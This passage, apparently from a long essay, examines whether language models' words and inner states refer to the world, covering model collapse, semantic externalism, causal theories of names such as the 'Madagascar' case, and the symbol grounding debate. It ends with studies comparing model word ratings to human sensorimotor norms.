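Here *φ* is the chance that fresh text supplies the item, *σ* is the chance that copied text passes it on, and *u* is the chance that the item has changed since the last generation. Suppose fresh text supplies 40% of items (*φ* = 0.4) and copying preserves 90% (*σ* = 0.9). If nothing changes (*u* = 0), the share settles at about 87%. If a fifth of the items change each generation (*u* = 0.2), it settles at about 70%.

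Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people who moved between cities. In one set of runs, each generation continued from the previous generation's parameters, and 30% of its text was fresh. When nobody moved, the models named the right city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved between generations, they named the right city for 28% and a former home for 21%. With entirely fresh text, they named the right city for 53% and a former home for at most 3%. A word whose old sense has died out is like a person who has moved, because the copied text is now wrong. A word that has gained a sense and kept the old one is more like new vocabulary, because the copied text lacks the new sense but doesn't contradict it.

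Filtering the model-written text gives mixed results, depending on what the filter selects. Guo and colleagues used a larger language model to test the passages on tasks such as question answering and summarising, and kept the 70% that did best. Irregular verb forms then fell by 15% instead of 43%. The models also kept a consistent relation between sentence structure and meaning, which declined with a random 70%. Le instead kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable. This left 5% of the rare words, compared with 57% for a random half, because rare words make a passage less probable.

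The successful filter resembles Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed listener because it tested whether a reader that had not adapted to the text could still recover its content. But that reader was also a language model, so the improvement doesn't show that an outside fact is necessary. Other remedies also work without one. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses a detector of machine-written text to choose training examples when their origin is unknown. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes training to ignore words the model already predicts with high confidence, and reports that models could then train on more than 2.3 times as much model-written text before collapse began.

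There is less evidence on checks against facts. Le did not test any, but cites Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that verifying model-written data can prevent collapse, and Yi and colleagues (2026), who found that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. Like a reward for right answers, such a check would keep a passage that used "punk" for "child" but reached the right result, and it wouldn't protect the rare sense of "crane" unless some question depended on it.

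Fresh human text protects rare senses of words more directly, because it contains them wherever people still use them. A model with no sensorimotor grounding of its own can keep a rare sense, or learn that it has changed, from this text alone, as long as people who know the difference keep writing and enough of their writing reaches the model.

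## Can a model take its meanings from the people whose words it learned?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, though, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

Putnam's explanation was that other people can tell the trees apart, and he shared the word "elm" with them. A text-only model might be in a similar position, since it learned the word from people who had seen elms. It would then have referential grounding without any sensorimotor grounding of its own.

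### Referring to things one cannot recognise

Putnam argued against two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together. One was that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The other was that the meaning determines which things the word applies to. If both were true, two people in the same psychological state would always use a word for the same things.

Putnam's best-known counterexample is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what they called "water", yet one was referring to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Philosophers call this view semantic externalism,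 because it makes a word's referent depend partly on facts outside the speaker.

Putnam thought that people in 1750 used "water" for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around them, even though there were no experts yet who could say what made it the same. With "elm" and "gold", people do rely on experts. Many people wear gold rings, but few can test whether a ring is gold, so the rest rely on those who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to run, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

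Saul Kripke explained names through their history. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) describes his idea that someone gives a thing a name, others learn the name from them, and the referent passes down the chain of speakers. Michaelson's parents, for example, named their dog Randy. If a typo made the dog famous as "Candy", people using that name would still be referring to the same dog. Kripke also required that anyone learning a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

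*Individualism and the Mental* (Tyler Burge, 1979) describes a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. In the version given in *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the man gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong. He had a false belief about arthritis even though he misunderstood what arthritis is. Burge then imagined the same man in a community that also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There, his belief would not be about arthritis, and it could be true. The reviewer thinks this goes further than Putnam, because it shows that facts outside a person help determine his thoughts as well as what his words refer to.

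If the patient had a private concept that covered thighs, as one reply holds, then the doctor only taught him something about a word, and he could have answered that his thigh still had the condition he meant. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that the example comes close to showing what either externalists or their opponents say it shows.

### From a student to a language model

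Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same words in sand, the marks would not refer to anyone.

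Suppose a model learns from the sentence that Luke read, then produces the same false claim. Sceptics argue that its word "Peano" can't refer, because the model received only strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it is about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the people who wrote those strings were continuing a practice of using the name that goes back to Peano. That history determines whom Luke refers to, whether or not he knows it. On their account, whether the model's word refers to Peano depends mainly on whether the model belongs to the community that shares this practice.

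They don't claim to have settled this. Their initial evidence is that models such as ChatGPT use language in ordinary ways, which is weak support because sceptics worry that the output only resembles meaningful language. Their closing thought experiment is stronger. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write normal messages, including one about Peano. If Izzy can refer to Peano, reference doesn't require sensorimotor grounding. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so a critic could accept that he refers to Peano and still deny that a model can.

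A model may also belong to too many communities. It learns "football" from British and American writers, who use the word for different sports, so its training may not determine which sport the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make a model's reference indeterminate, but point out that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Their claim is about whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. A photocopy of Luke's message is about Peano, but we wouldn't conclude that the photocopier has referred to him. This limit makes their claim easier to accept, but we learn less about the model from it. They also mention Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who think that models don't belong to our speech communities but that their words still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

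### Does a model intend to keep a word's referent?

One objection is that models can't meet Kripke's condition because they have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this depends on which intention reference requires. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's main beliefs, because Luke's belief fits Gödel and yet he refers to someone else. A more plausible requirement is that the speaker intends to use the word for whatever it refers to in her community. This intention can't take much reflection, since small children use names successfully without thinking about speech communities. Ants don't have it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do. One could argue that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

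In Kripke's account, a speaker continues a word's old use by intending to refer to the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention and starts a new use. Pretraining may help preserve old uses without any intention, because it adjusts the model towards the ways the writers of its training text used each word. Rewarding a model only for the result doesn't adjust it in this way. When Lee and colleagues' translation network began to write "punk" for "child", its messages could be false statements about punks or true statements about children in a new code. If the network had no intentions, we can't use Kripke's condition to decide which they were.

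### Who gets to correct a chatbot?

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models, because the two have different functions. A language model such as GPT-3 has the function of continuing text, so it needs to represent only words. A medical chatbot has the function of diagnosing people, so it needs to represent rashes and headaches.

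Butlin then uses social externalism, the idea behind Burge's example, to argue that the chatbot can share our concepts of these things. It can do this by deferring to people who know more. Suppose it calls a mark from a marker pen a "tattoo" and the user corrects it. If it changes its use of the word to match, it has done what Burge's patient did. It can also share a concept by tracking what the concept refers to. If an internal state becomes active when users report headaches, and users mostly report them when they have them, the state is reliably connected to headaches through other people's words.

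The chatbot's ignorance is unusual, because it may know what every textbook says about headaches without ever having had one. Butlin thinks it can still share enough of our concept to understand the word. Someone who thinks that having the concept of pain requires having felt pain would disagree, though the objection would be weaker for words such as "rash" or "arthritis".

Butlin's distinction is harder to apply now, because current chatbots are language models with further training. He holds that a system's function comes from what shaped it, so training a model to give correct medical answers could give it a function that concerns illness. Other accounts use training itself to explain what a model's inner states are about, without requiring the model to borrow meanings from a community.

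Deference also requires giving way to the right people. Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction, but he might not have accepted a stranger's. Many models are less selective about definitions in a prompt. Wu and colleagues found that they often adopt one even when told to ignore it. Outside the prompt, their usage stays fixed until someone retrains them. A model that looks up a term in a medical reference comes closer to deferring to experts.

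### The internalist alternative

Not everyone accepts the externalist starting point. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) cites Giosue Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who call their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen an internalist rejoinder.

Internalists hold that a word's meaning is something in the speaker's mind. On one version, a meaning is an instruction for building a concept, and referring is something people do with words on particular occasions. A word's history could then connect a model's output to Peano without giving the output meaning for the model. That would depend on whether the model has suitable concepts for its words to call up. Experiments that change a model's internal state for "book" and observe the result are more direct evidence on that question than the word's history.

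Internalists still have to explain why Luke's message is a false claim about Peano. They might say that his readers take it to be about Peano, or that Luke was trying to talk about the man others call Peano. The second answer relies on the community again, this time through Luke's own thoughts, and so again raises the question of whether a model has such thoughts.

### A name that moved while everyone tried to keep it

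In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans presented a problem for the idea that names keep their referents through a chain of speakers. His example was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Michaelson gives a slightly simplified account of how the name's referent changed.

Marco Polo heard the name "Madagascar" and meant to use it as the sailors he met did, but he mistakenly came to believe that the place was an island. European mapmakers followed his account and drew a large island called Madagascar off the east coast of Africa. In this story, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias and his crew came upon a large island there around 1500, and the crew took it for the one on their maps. The real crew called it Saint Lawrence, and John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), suggests that the decisive shift came later in the same century. Everyone in the story meant to keep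 using the name for the same place, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

A simple chain view can't explain this, because the chain leads back to the mainland and nobody decided to rename anything. Kripke later suggested that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link to the original use. Michael Devitt proposed that the reference changes gradually, with each use prompted by the island itself weakening the name's tie to its old referent. Michaelson objects that this requires some way of weighing old uses against new ones. He proposes instead that people can name something unintentionally, and that later events help determine whether they have. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" counted as the start of scat singing only because others took up the style. In the same way, the crew's use of "Madagascar" counted as a new naming because people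 kept using it for the island.

Evans instead gave up the idea that the chain fixes the referent. In *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, Yang (2017) summarises Evans's view as holding that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island. Evans also required a shared practice. The definition Sfetcu quotes in *La théorie causale de la référence de Gareth Evans* begins with a community whose members are known to use the name for its referent.

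### Three models and one name

Suppose we trained one model on everything written up to 1250, a second on everything up to 1550 and a third on everything up to today. These philosophers had human speakers in mind, but their views suggest the following referents for each model's word "Madagascar":

| View | Text up to 1250 | Text up to 1550 | Text up to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chain from the first naming | mainland | mainland | mainland |
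| Chain with unintentional namings (Michaelson) | mainland | either, depending on which practice the use continues | island |
| Deference to experts | mainland | either, depending on which experts count | island |
| Dominant source of information (Evans) | mainland | unclear | island |

The simple chain view gives the wrong answer for the current model. The other views differ mainly over the 1550 model, whose training text mixes reports from the mainland, Polo's mistake and accounts by sailors who had seen the island. Deferring to experts doesn't settle what that model refers to, because people on the mainland coast and sailors back from the island were experts on different places.

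Evans's view applies easily to a language model, because the model's training text is a body of information whose parts could in principle be traced to their sources. But Yang argues that the view gives odd results when the information has the wrong source. Luke may be an example. If the writer he relied on confused two mathematicians, then Luke's only information about "Peano" came from Gödel's work, yet Luke still seems to refer to Peano. A model trained on thousands of copies of that mistake would raise the same problem.

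The views also differ on an outdated model. If someone today asked the 1250 model whether Madagascar is an island, its answer would be that Madagascar is part of the mainland. On Evans's view, the answer is true of the old referent, the mainland, but the user's word refers to the island. On the simple chain view, the answer is also true, and the user's word refers to the mainland too. If the model's word takes its referent from the user's community, the answer is a false statement about the island.

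Michaelson's discussion of a hermit called Olop suggests one way to decide. Olop lives on Madagascar and is moved in his sleep to an identical island on Twin Earth. Most philosophers think his word "Madagascar" would refer to the new island only after he had lived there for some time. A model with fixed parameters never builds up such a history, because each conversation starts from the same parameters. By that standard, the 1250 model's "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland, however many people asked it about the island.

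No experiment on a model's hidden states could show whether it takes its meanings from the people whose words it learned. Two models trained in the same way on identical texts, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, could have the same parameters, and activation patching would then give the same results in both. If Putnam is right, their word "water" would still refer to different liquids.

### What a borrowed referent does for reliability

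A concept can fail the test of fit only if it has a referent. The claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic is a mistake only because "Peano" refers to someone who didn't prove it. But Luke can refer to Peano while believing almost nothing true about him, so inheriting a referent doesn't make a concept fit better. It doesn't make a concept consistent either. Putnam could have called the same tree an elm on Monday and a beech on Tuesday, and his words would still have referred to elms and beeches.

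A borrowed referent helps most with correction. Burge's doctor could correct his patient because both were talking about arthritis. If a model's word "elm" refers to elms, a botanist who disagrees with what it writes is correcting it rather than changing the subject. The model still needs someone else to notice the mistake, because the referent alone gives it no way to check. Sainsbury (2025) finds a related tension in Evans's work between how easily people acquire a name and how much Evans required for thinking about the thing it names. A model could have a word that refers to elms without having any way to pick out an elm.

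The Madagascar case shows how long a mistake can last when people rely on one another's words, since about two hundred years passed between Polo's travels and Dias's voyage. In Michaelson's version, the crew found an island where their maps showed one, so their sensorimotor contact with it seemed to confirm that they were using the name correctly. To discover the mistake, they would have had to compare their use of the name with how people on the mainland used it.

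Putnam thought that we could hardly use words such as "elm" if nobody could recognise an elm. A model that borrows its referents therefore depends on people who can examine the things themselves, both for those referents and for corrections. If those people stopped writing, the model's words might keep their referents through the existing chain, but others would be much less likely to notice its mistakes about elms.

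## Can a model trained only on text have inner states about the world?

Even if a language model's words refer to cities and bridges because people's words do, its internal states might track only patterns in text. A model's concepts are internal states, so they can be right or wrong about the world only if those states can be about the world.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents the best-known argument that a model trained only on text can't have inner states about the world. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's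 place.

The octopus gets away with small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail. Their argument about meaning runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate.
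2. The octopus receives only the forms.
3. The forms alone don't show what they are related to.
4. So the octopus can't learn meaning, however well it predicts the next message.
5. A model that learns only from text is in the octopus's position.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bear attacks, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not do. This doesn't refute their argument, because the octopus had only overheard two islanders chatting, whereas a model has probably read a great deal about bear attacks. Bender and Koller could say that the model is still only predicting forms.

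Their opponents mostly dispute the third premise. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that a model doesn't understand language as people do, but objects that text is not a collection of arbitrary marks. "Paris" often appears near "Louvre" and "Seine" because of where the museum and the river are. The first premise also limits what the argument can show. If meaning depends on speakers' intentions, the octopus may fail to understand A and still have a state about bears, just as a frog can have a state about flies without knowing anything about anyone's intentions.

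### A thousand words to start from

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad still holds his 1990 view that a learner can rely on definitions only after connecting some words directly to things. He now puts more emphasis on action, because the learner has to act and find out whether she was right. Someone who picks wild berries, for example, learns which features distinguish the berries that make her ill.

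Harnad and his colleagues estimated how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions alone. They treated the dictionary as a network that links each word to the words in its definition, and looked for the smallest set of starting words that would be enough. That set can be as small as about 1,000 words.

On Harnad's view, a text-only model has no grounded words to start from, so definitions can't help it. Adding a camera wouldn't be enough, because the model must also be able to act on the things it sees. He says models pass written tests by cheating, since they can draw on nearly everything people have written. He would instead test whether a robot's words fit what it does with the things they name.

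Harnad adds that a person can still learn from a model. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a chatbot's definition, because only the learner needs the words to be grounded. So his argument against the models does not count against relying on what they write, since an ungrounded source can be accurate.

If a learner must acquire some words directly, the dictionary result shows how few are needed. It doesn't resolve the dispute over whether sensing and acting are the only way to acquire them.

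### Going round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models have no grounding of their own. They say models succeed by bypassing the grounding problem. Models recombine text written by people, who connect words to things by seeing and handling those things and by answering to each other for what they say. On this account, a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" has learned that people write such sentences, not that Paris is the capital.

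Floridi and colleagues compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world, one through reliable texts and one through a model. Let *h* be the person's situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. An answer is sound if

*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*),

where *P*AI(*h*) is the set of claims a reader takes from the model's answer, and *P*human(*h*) is the set that an ideally careful person could draw from the texts. Any claim outside the second set is a hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a customer about a refund rule that was not in the airline's policy.

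A shopping company's chatbot fails the same test when it gives correct advice about programming, because the company's texts don't cover programming. A false claim passes if the trusted texts contain it, as Floridi and colleagues acknowledge. So the test measures how faithful an answer is to its sources, not whether a concept fits the things it is about.

Their diagram has an arrow from people to the world, representing experience, but none from the model to the world. The missing arrow expresses their view but doesn't prove it; they support the view with a demanding idea of contact with the world. They also deny grounding to models that process images and to current robots, because these work with digital representations and have no experience. Their disagreement with the other side is therefore mainly about whether a state can be about something without experience, and less about text.

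### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2023) challenges part of that requirement by arguing that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but can't sense anything. Such a being might do mathematics, for instance. If pure thinkers are possible, the fact that language models lack senses isn't enough to show that they don't think. Chalmers doesn't conclude that the models think, and he accepts that a pure thinker could have only some kinds of thought.

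His argument better supports the claim that a text-only model can have inner states about numbers than the claim that it can have them about cities. A being with no senses might grasp a pattern of points and distances, but something would have to make that pattern represent French cities rather than atoms in a crystal. A language model is causally linked to France through what people have written about the country, but it is unclear whether that link is enough.

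### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can have inner states about the world. On their account, a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful. Carrying information isn't enough by itself because it is so common. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Cojocariu notes, but nobody thinks they represent it.

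In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that a simple linear calculation on Llama 2's hidden states could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of many places when the model processed their names.

Such a state easily meets the information condition. Travellers and surveyors established where Lyon is, others wrote timetables and news reports that depend on its location, and the model's parameters depend on those texts. If Lyon were on the coast, people would have written different things about it, and the state would have differed too. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through similar chains. They grant that a model depends on such chains for everything, which is a substantial difference from animals.

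The selection condition is harder to judge, because different stages of training reward different things. Reno, Nevada, lies northwest of San Diego, but it is easy to assume that it lies northeast, because most of Nevada is east of California. Suppose a model has to complete "From San Diego, Reno lies to the":

| Training | What it rewards | Completion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| next-word prediction | the word the writer used | whichever direction most writers gave |
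| human ratings for accuracy | an answer the rater thinks is true | "northwest" if the rater checks a map, perhaps "northeast" if not |
| automatic check against a map | an answer that matches the map | "northwest" |

Next-word training rewards a model for tracking where cities are only to the extent that this affects what people write. The effect is usually large enough to make an inner state that tracks location useful, since people write about routes, climates and borders, which all depend on location. But where most writers share a mistake, the training favours the mistake. One could therefore say that it selects the state because it tracks where people write that cities are. Rewarding accuracy can separate this from tracking where cities actually are, provided that someone or something checks the model's answers against a map.

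Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on this later training. They claim only tentatively that prediction alone can give a model inner states about the world, and think this is most plausible in tightly constrained domains such as board games. Models trained only to predict legal moves have formed states that track the positions of the pieces, and changing those states changes the predicted moves. The board determines which moves are legal, so the record of moves doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the board, whereas text about cities always depends on what people believe about them.

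Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict words does nothing else. They call it a fallacy because it confuses what training rewards with a full description of what the trained system does. Still, calculating latitudes from a model's inner states shows only that the states contain this information, not that the model uses it.

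### Did training select the state or only leave it in place?

In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) adopt an account on which training selected a mechanism for an effect only if it kept mechanisms of that type because they produced the effect. Natural selection fits this description, since some variants survive and others don't. It is less clear that gradient training does, because it adjusts a single set of parameters. They leave this open, but say that anyone who appeals to selection has to explain what the variants are and how training keeps or replaces them.

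They tested a small agent that follows commands such as "RED WEST" on a 10-by-10 plane, where the colour identifies a landmark and the direction specifies which way to go from it. The agent succeeded on seven of eight commands. When they stopped it from combining the second word with the first, it failed on all seven. Combining the words clearly contributes to the agent's success now, but they don't claim to have shown that training kept this mechanism for that reason, because it could be a by-product of something else that training rewarded.

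Another difficulty is that next-word training has already produced the state for cities by the time developers begin to reward accuracy, so later training may preserve it simply because nothing disturbs it. Quigley and Maynard suggest retraining with different rewards as one kind of control, which would be straightforward here. Researchers could reward one copy of a model for accurate answers about places and another for something unrelated, such as polite wording. If the state changed in the same way in both copies, rewards for accuracy would not explain why it is there. If it became more accurate only in the first copy, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have better evidence than they have now.

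### A connection on loan

Cojocariu accepts that training selects some states over others, but asks what it selects them for. A frog's detector represents flies, and the frog needs those same flies to eat, so it goes hungry if the detector fires at shadows instead. A model that misplaces Reno faces no comparable consequence. A rater compares its answer with her own beliefs and scores it, so the model receives only a score for a piece of text. In Cojocariu's view, the rater is the one in contact with the world, and the model has that contact only through her.

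Cojocariu contrasts how a frog and a language model carry information about the world. The frog's fly detector stops responding when the fly leaves its field of view, but a model's state for fire has no such live link to any fire. Instead, fires affected people, those people wrote texts, and the texts shaped the model's parameters. Cojocariu calls this history causal ancestry and distinguishes it from causal coupling, the live link that the frog's detector has. He compares the model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the terrain.

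The comparison doesn't clearly support Cojocariu's view. A map copied from other maps still represents the terrain, so a traveller who gets lost can say the map is wrong. Similarly, a student's idea of an electron is about electrons, even though it comes from textbooks and from exam marks, which are judgements about pieces of text. Cojocariu could reply that the student builds on direct contact with other things. But he would then be giving up his general objection to borrowed connections and relying on Harnad's claim that some concepts must first be acquired through the senses.

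The objection also fits some kinds of training better than others. Developers reward models for writing programs that run and pass tests, and the test results don't depend on what a rater believes. But people write the tests, and the results provide little information about facts such as where Reno is.

Another worry is that the two conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asks about PID controllers, simple devices that can, for example, keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune these devices' internal states to guide successful behaviour too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents temperature in a minimal way, because they don't claim that representation requires a mind. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to think representation requires more than information and selection.

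### Reference as a profile

Rhee describes reference as a profile, a structured set of ways of using an expression and correcting its use. He thinks much of the debate treats reference too simply, as a link from one word to one thing. Someone who refers to Paris can say that it is the capital of France, connect it with the Louvre, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, and accept correction. No one uses the whole profile at once, and two people can talk about the same city with different memories and images of it. On this view, a model could have a derivative form of reference by inheriting parts of such profiles from text.

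Rhee also explains how training could build them. A model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. After each prediction, training lowers the loss *L* by changing each score against its gradient,

∂*L*/∂*z*ᵥ = *p*(*v*) − 1 if *v* is the correct token, and *p*(*v*) otherwise.

Suppose a model is trained on a text about someone who drove from Dallas to Paris without leaving Texas, and it gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and the correct token, "Texas", 0.1. The gradient is 0.6 for "France", which lowers its score, and −0.9 for "Texas", which raises its score. Every other token's score also falls in proportion to its probability. Each example therefore teaches the model both what belongs in that context and what doesn't, and over many examples it learns to distinguish the two cities named Paris.

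As evidence that such profiles affect what a model writes, Rhee cites a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is associated with the whole name "Golden Gate Bridge" rather than its separate words. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Because changing the feature changed what the model wrote, this is better evidence than a calculation that only reads off coordinates.

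A profile can be more or less complete, which suggests that a model refers to some things to a greater degree than others, but Rhee offers no measure of this. The profile also can't determine by itself what an expression refers to. Luke, the student who credits Peano with Gödel's proof, has a profile for "Peano" that fits Gödel better. Rhee avoids concluding that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel by keeping the historical chain that ties the name to Peano, and uses the profile to explain how a model selects and applies what it has inherited. The profile then explains the model's skill with the name, but Cojocariu can still ask whether an inherited tie is enough.

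### Could norms make the problem idle?

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. In his view, the problem arises only if we make questionable assumptions about meaning or the mind, for example that a mind works by manipulating inner symbols that then need to be connected to things. If the meaning of a word lies in the norms for using it, as Wittgenstein suggested, words don't need a further connection to things.

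According to Floridi and colleagues, he holds that models take part in some of these norm-governed practices because developers train them on human feedback. They reply that following a norm requires the ability to give reasons and to answer for what one says. A low score changes a model's parameters, but the model doesn't treat the score as a reason. They conclude that people use models in these practices but that the models themselves don't take part.

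This reply challenges the idea that models are participants, but it doesn't show that words need something beyond norms of use. Those norms already involve the world, though. People use "northwest" correctly only if they apply it to what lies northwest, so someone has to look at a map or a compass to find out whether a model has used it correctly. Even if Gubelmann is right that there is no general gap between words and things, we still have to ask whether a model's words fit the world.

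### When a state is about something and wrong

Suppose a model tells a user that Reno lies northeast of San Diego. The views agree that the answer is wrong, but they describe the mistake differently and suggest different remedies:

| View | What has gone wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | the user reads a false claim into words that have no grounding for the model | people who check; for grounding itself, a robot that learns by acting |
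| Floridi and colleagues | the answer departs from reliable texts, or repeats an error in them | better texts, and limits on what the model answers |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | an internal state may misrepresent where Reno lies | training that rewards answers for being true |
| Cojocariu | the model follows how people write about Reno | new text from people in contact with the place |
| Rhee | the model has applied the wrong profile, or an incomplete one | varied text that corrects the mistake |
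| Gubelmann | the model has broken a norm for using "northeast" | correction by competent speakers |

Most of these remedies are compatible, and a developer could use several without deciding who is right about meaning. The disagreement matters more when deciding what to correct. If a state represents Reno's position, researchers can find and change it, and expect answers about distances and routes to change too. If the model has learned only unconnected patterns of wording about Reno, they have less reason to expect that correcting one sentence will correct the next. Activation patching can help distinguish these cases, but it can't show whether the state is about Reno in the philosophers' sense.

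A state can also meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions without being accurate. A frog may snap at ten small dark things, only one of which is a fly. Its detector can still be about flies if catching the occasional fly explains why its ancestors survived, and it is then wrong nine times out of ten. A model's state representing the positions of cities could likewise be accurate for Paris but hundreds of miles off for a small town, because few texts depend on where the town is.

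Quigley and Maynard's agent shows another way this can happen. Its readings of single words were almost exact, with errors of at most 0.098 on the 10-by-10 plane. For "RED WEST", which they left out of its training, it missed by 0.580, more than the permitted 0.5. Adding its own readings of "RED" and "WEST" would have brought it within that limit. A test of single words would therefore have overstated the agent's reliability.

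Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states are about the world but don't divide it up as people do. For instance, a model might group cities by a mixture of location and how tourists write about them. A state that tracked this mixture well could still mislead anyone who took it to represent location alone.

Cojocariu predicts that a language model's concepts will become less reliable over time. He imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars and soon stop linking "outside" with fresh air, because going outside without a suit would kill them. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside as a way to relax until someone trains it on the settlers' writing about their new life. He takes this to show that the settlers are coupled to their world and the model isn't. But a model with cameras and fixed parameters could make the same suggestion, and a text-only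 model could avoid it after reading a page of the settlers' safety manual.

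## Which parts of human concepts can be learned from text alone?

A person's concept of a flower includes how it smells, how its petals feel, how people handle it and how pleasant they find it. A text-only model has to learn all of this from writing, and some parts may be easier to learn this way than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by giving language models the same rating tasks that psychologists had given to people.

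### Eighteen ratings for each word

The human ratings come from two sets of norms, which are averages of many people's ratings of single words. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words, and for the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000. Xu and colleagues used 18 of the dimensions:

| Group | Norms | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Glasgow | valence (good or bad), arousal (exciting or calming), dominance (how much control the word makes one feel), size, gender association, concreteness, imageability |
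| Sensory | Lancaster | touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight, interoception (sensations inside the body) |
| Motor | Lancaster | actions with the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and the rest of the head |

The sensory and motor comparisons covered the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. The models were PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. Under the Lancaster instructions, people rate how much "you" experience a concept by, for example, smelling it. When given to the models, this wording produced replies that they had no body. The team therefore replaced "you" with "human beings", so the task became predicting people's answers.

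For each dimension, the team computed the rank correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for valence and concreteness and 0.91 for imageability, but only 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance. It reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand or arm. These two are among its better sensory and motor results, since they come from a further check on dimensions where a model had exceeded 0.6. In all four models, the sensory and motor correlations were significantly weaker than the others.

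People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's ratings were any further from one person's than another person's were. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model was further away:

| Model | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
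| PaLM 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

They also compared whole arrangements of words, using the method David and Fomin used on the days of the week. The OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on the sensory ratings than on the non-sensorimotor ones (by 0.13 standard deviations), but far less well on the motor ratings (by 1.87). The Google models did worse on both the sensory and motor ratings than on the non-sensorimotor ones, by more than two standard deviations each.

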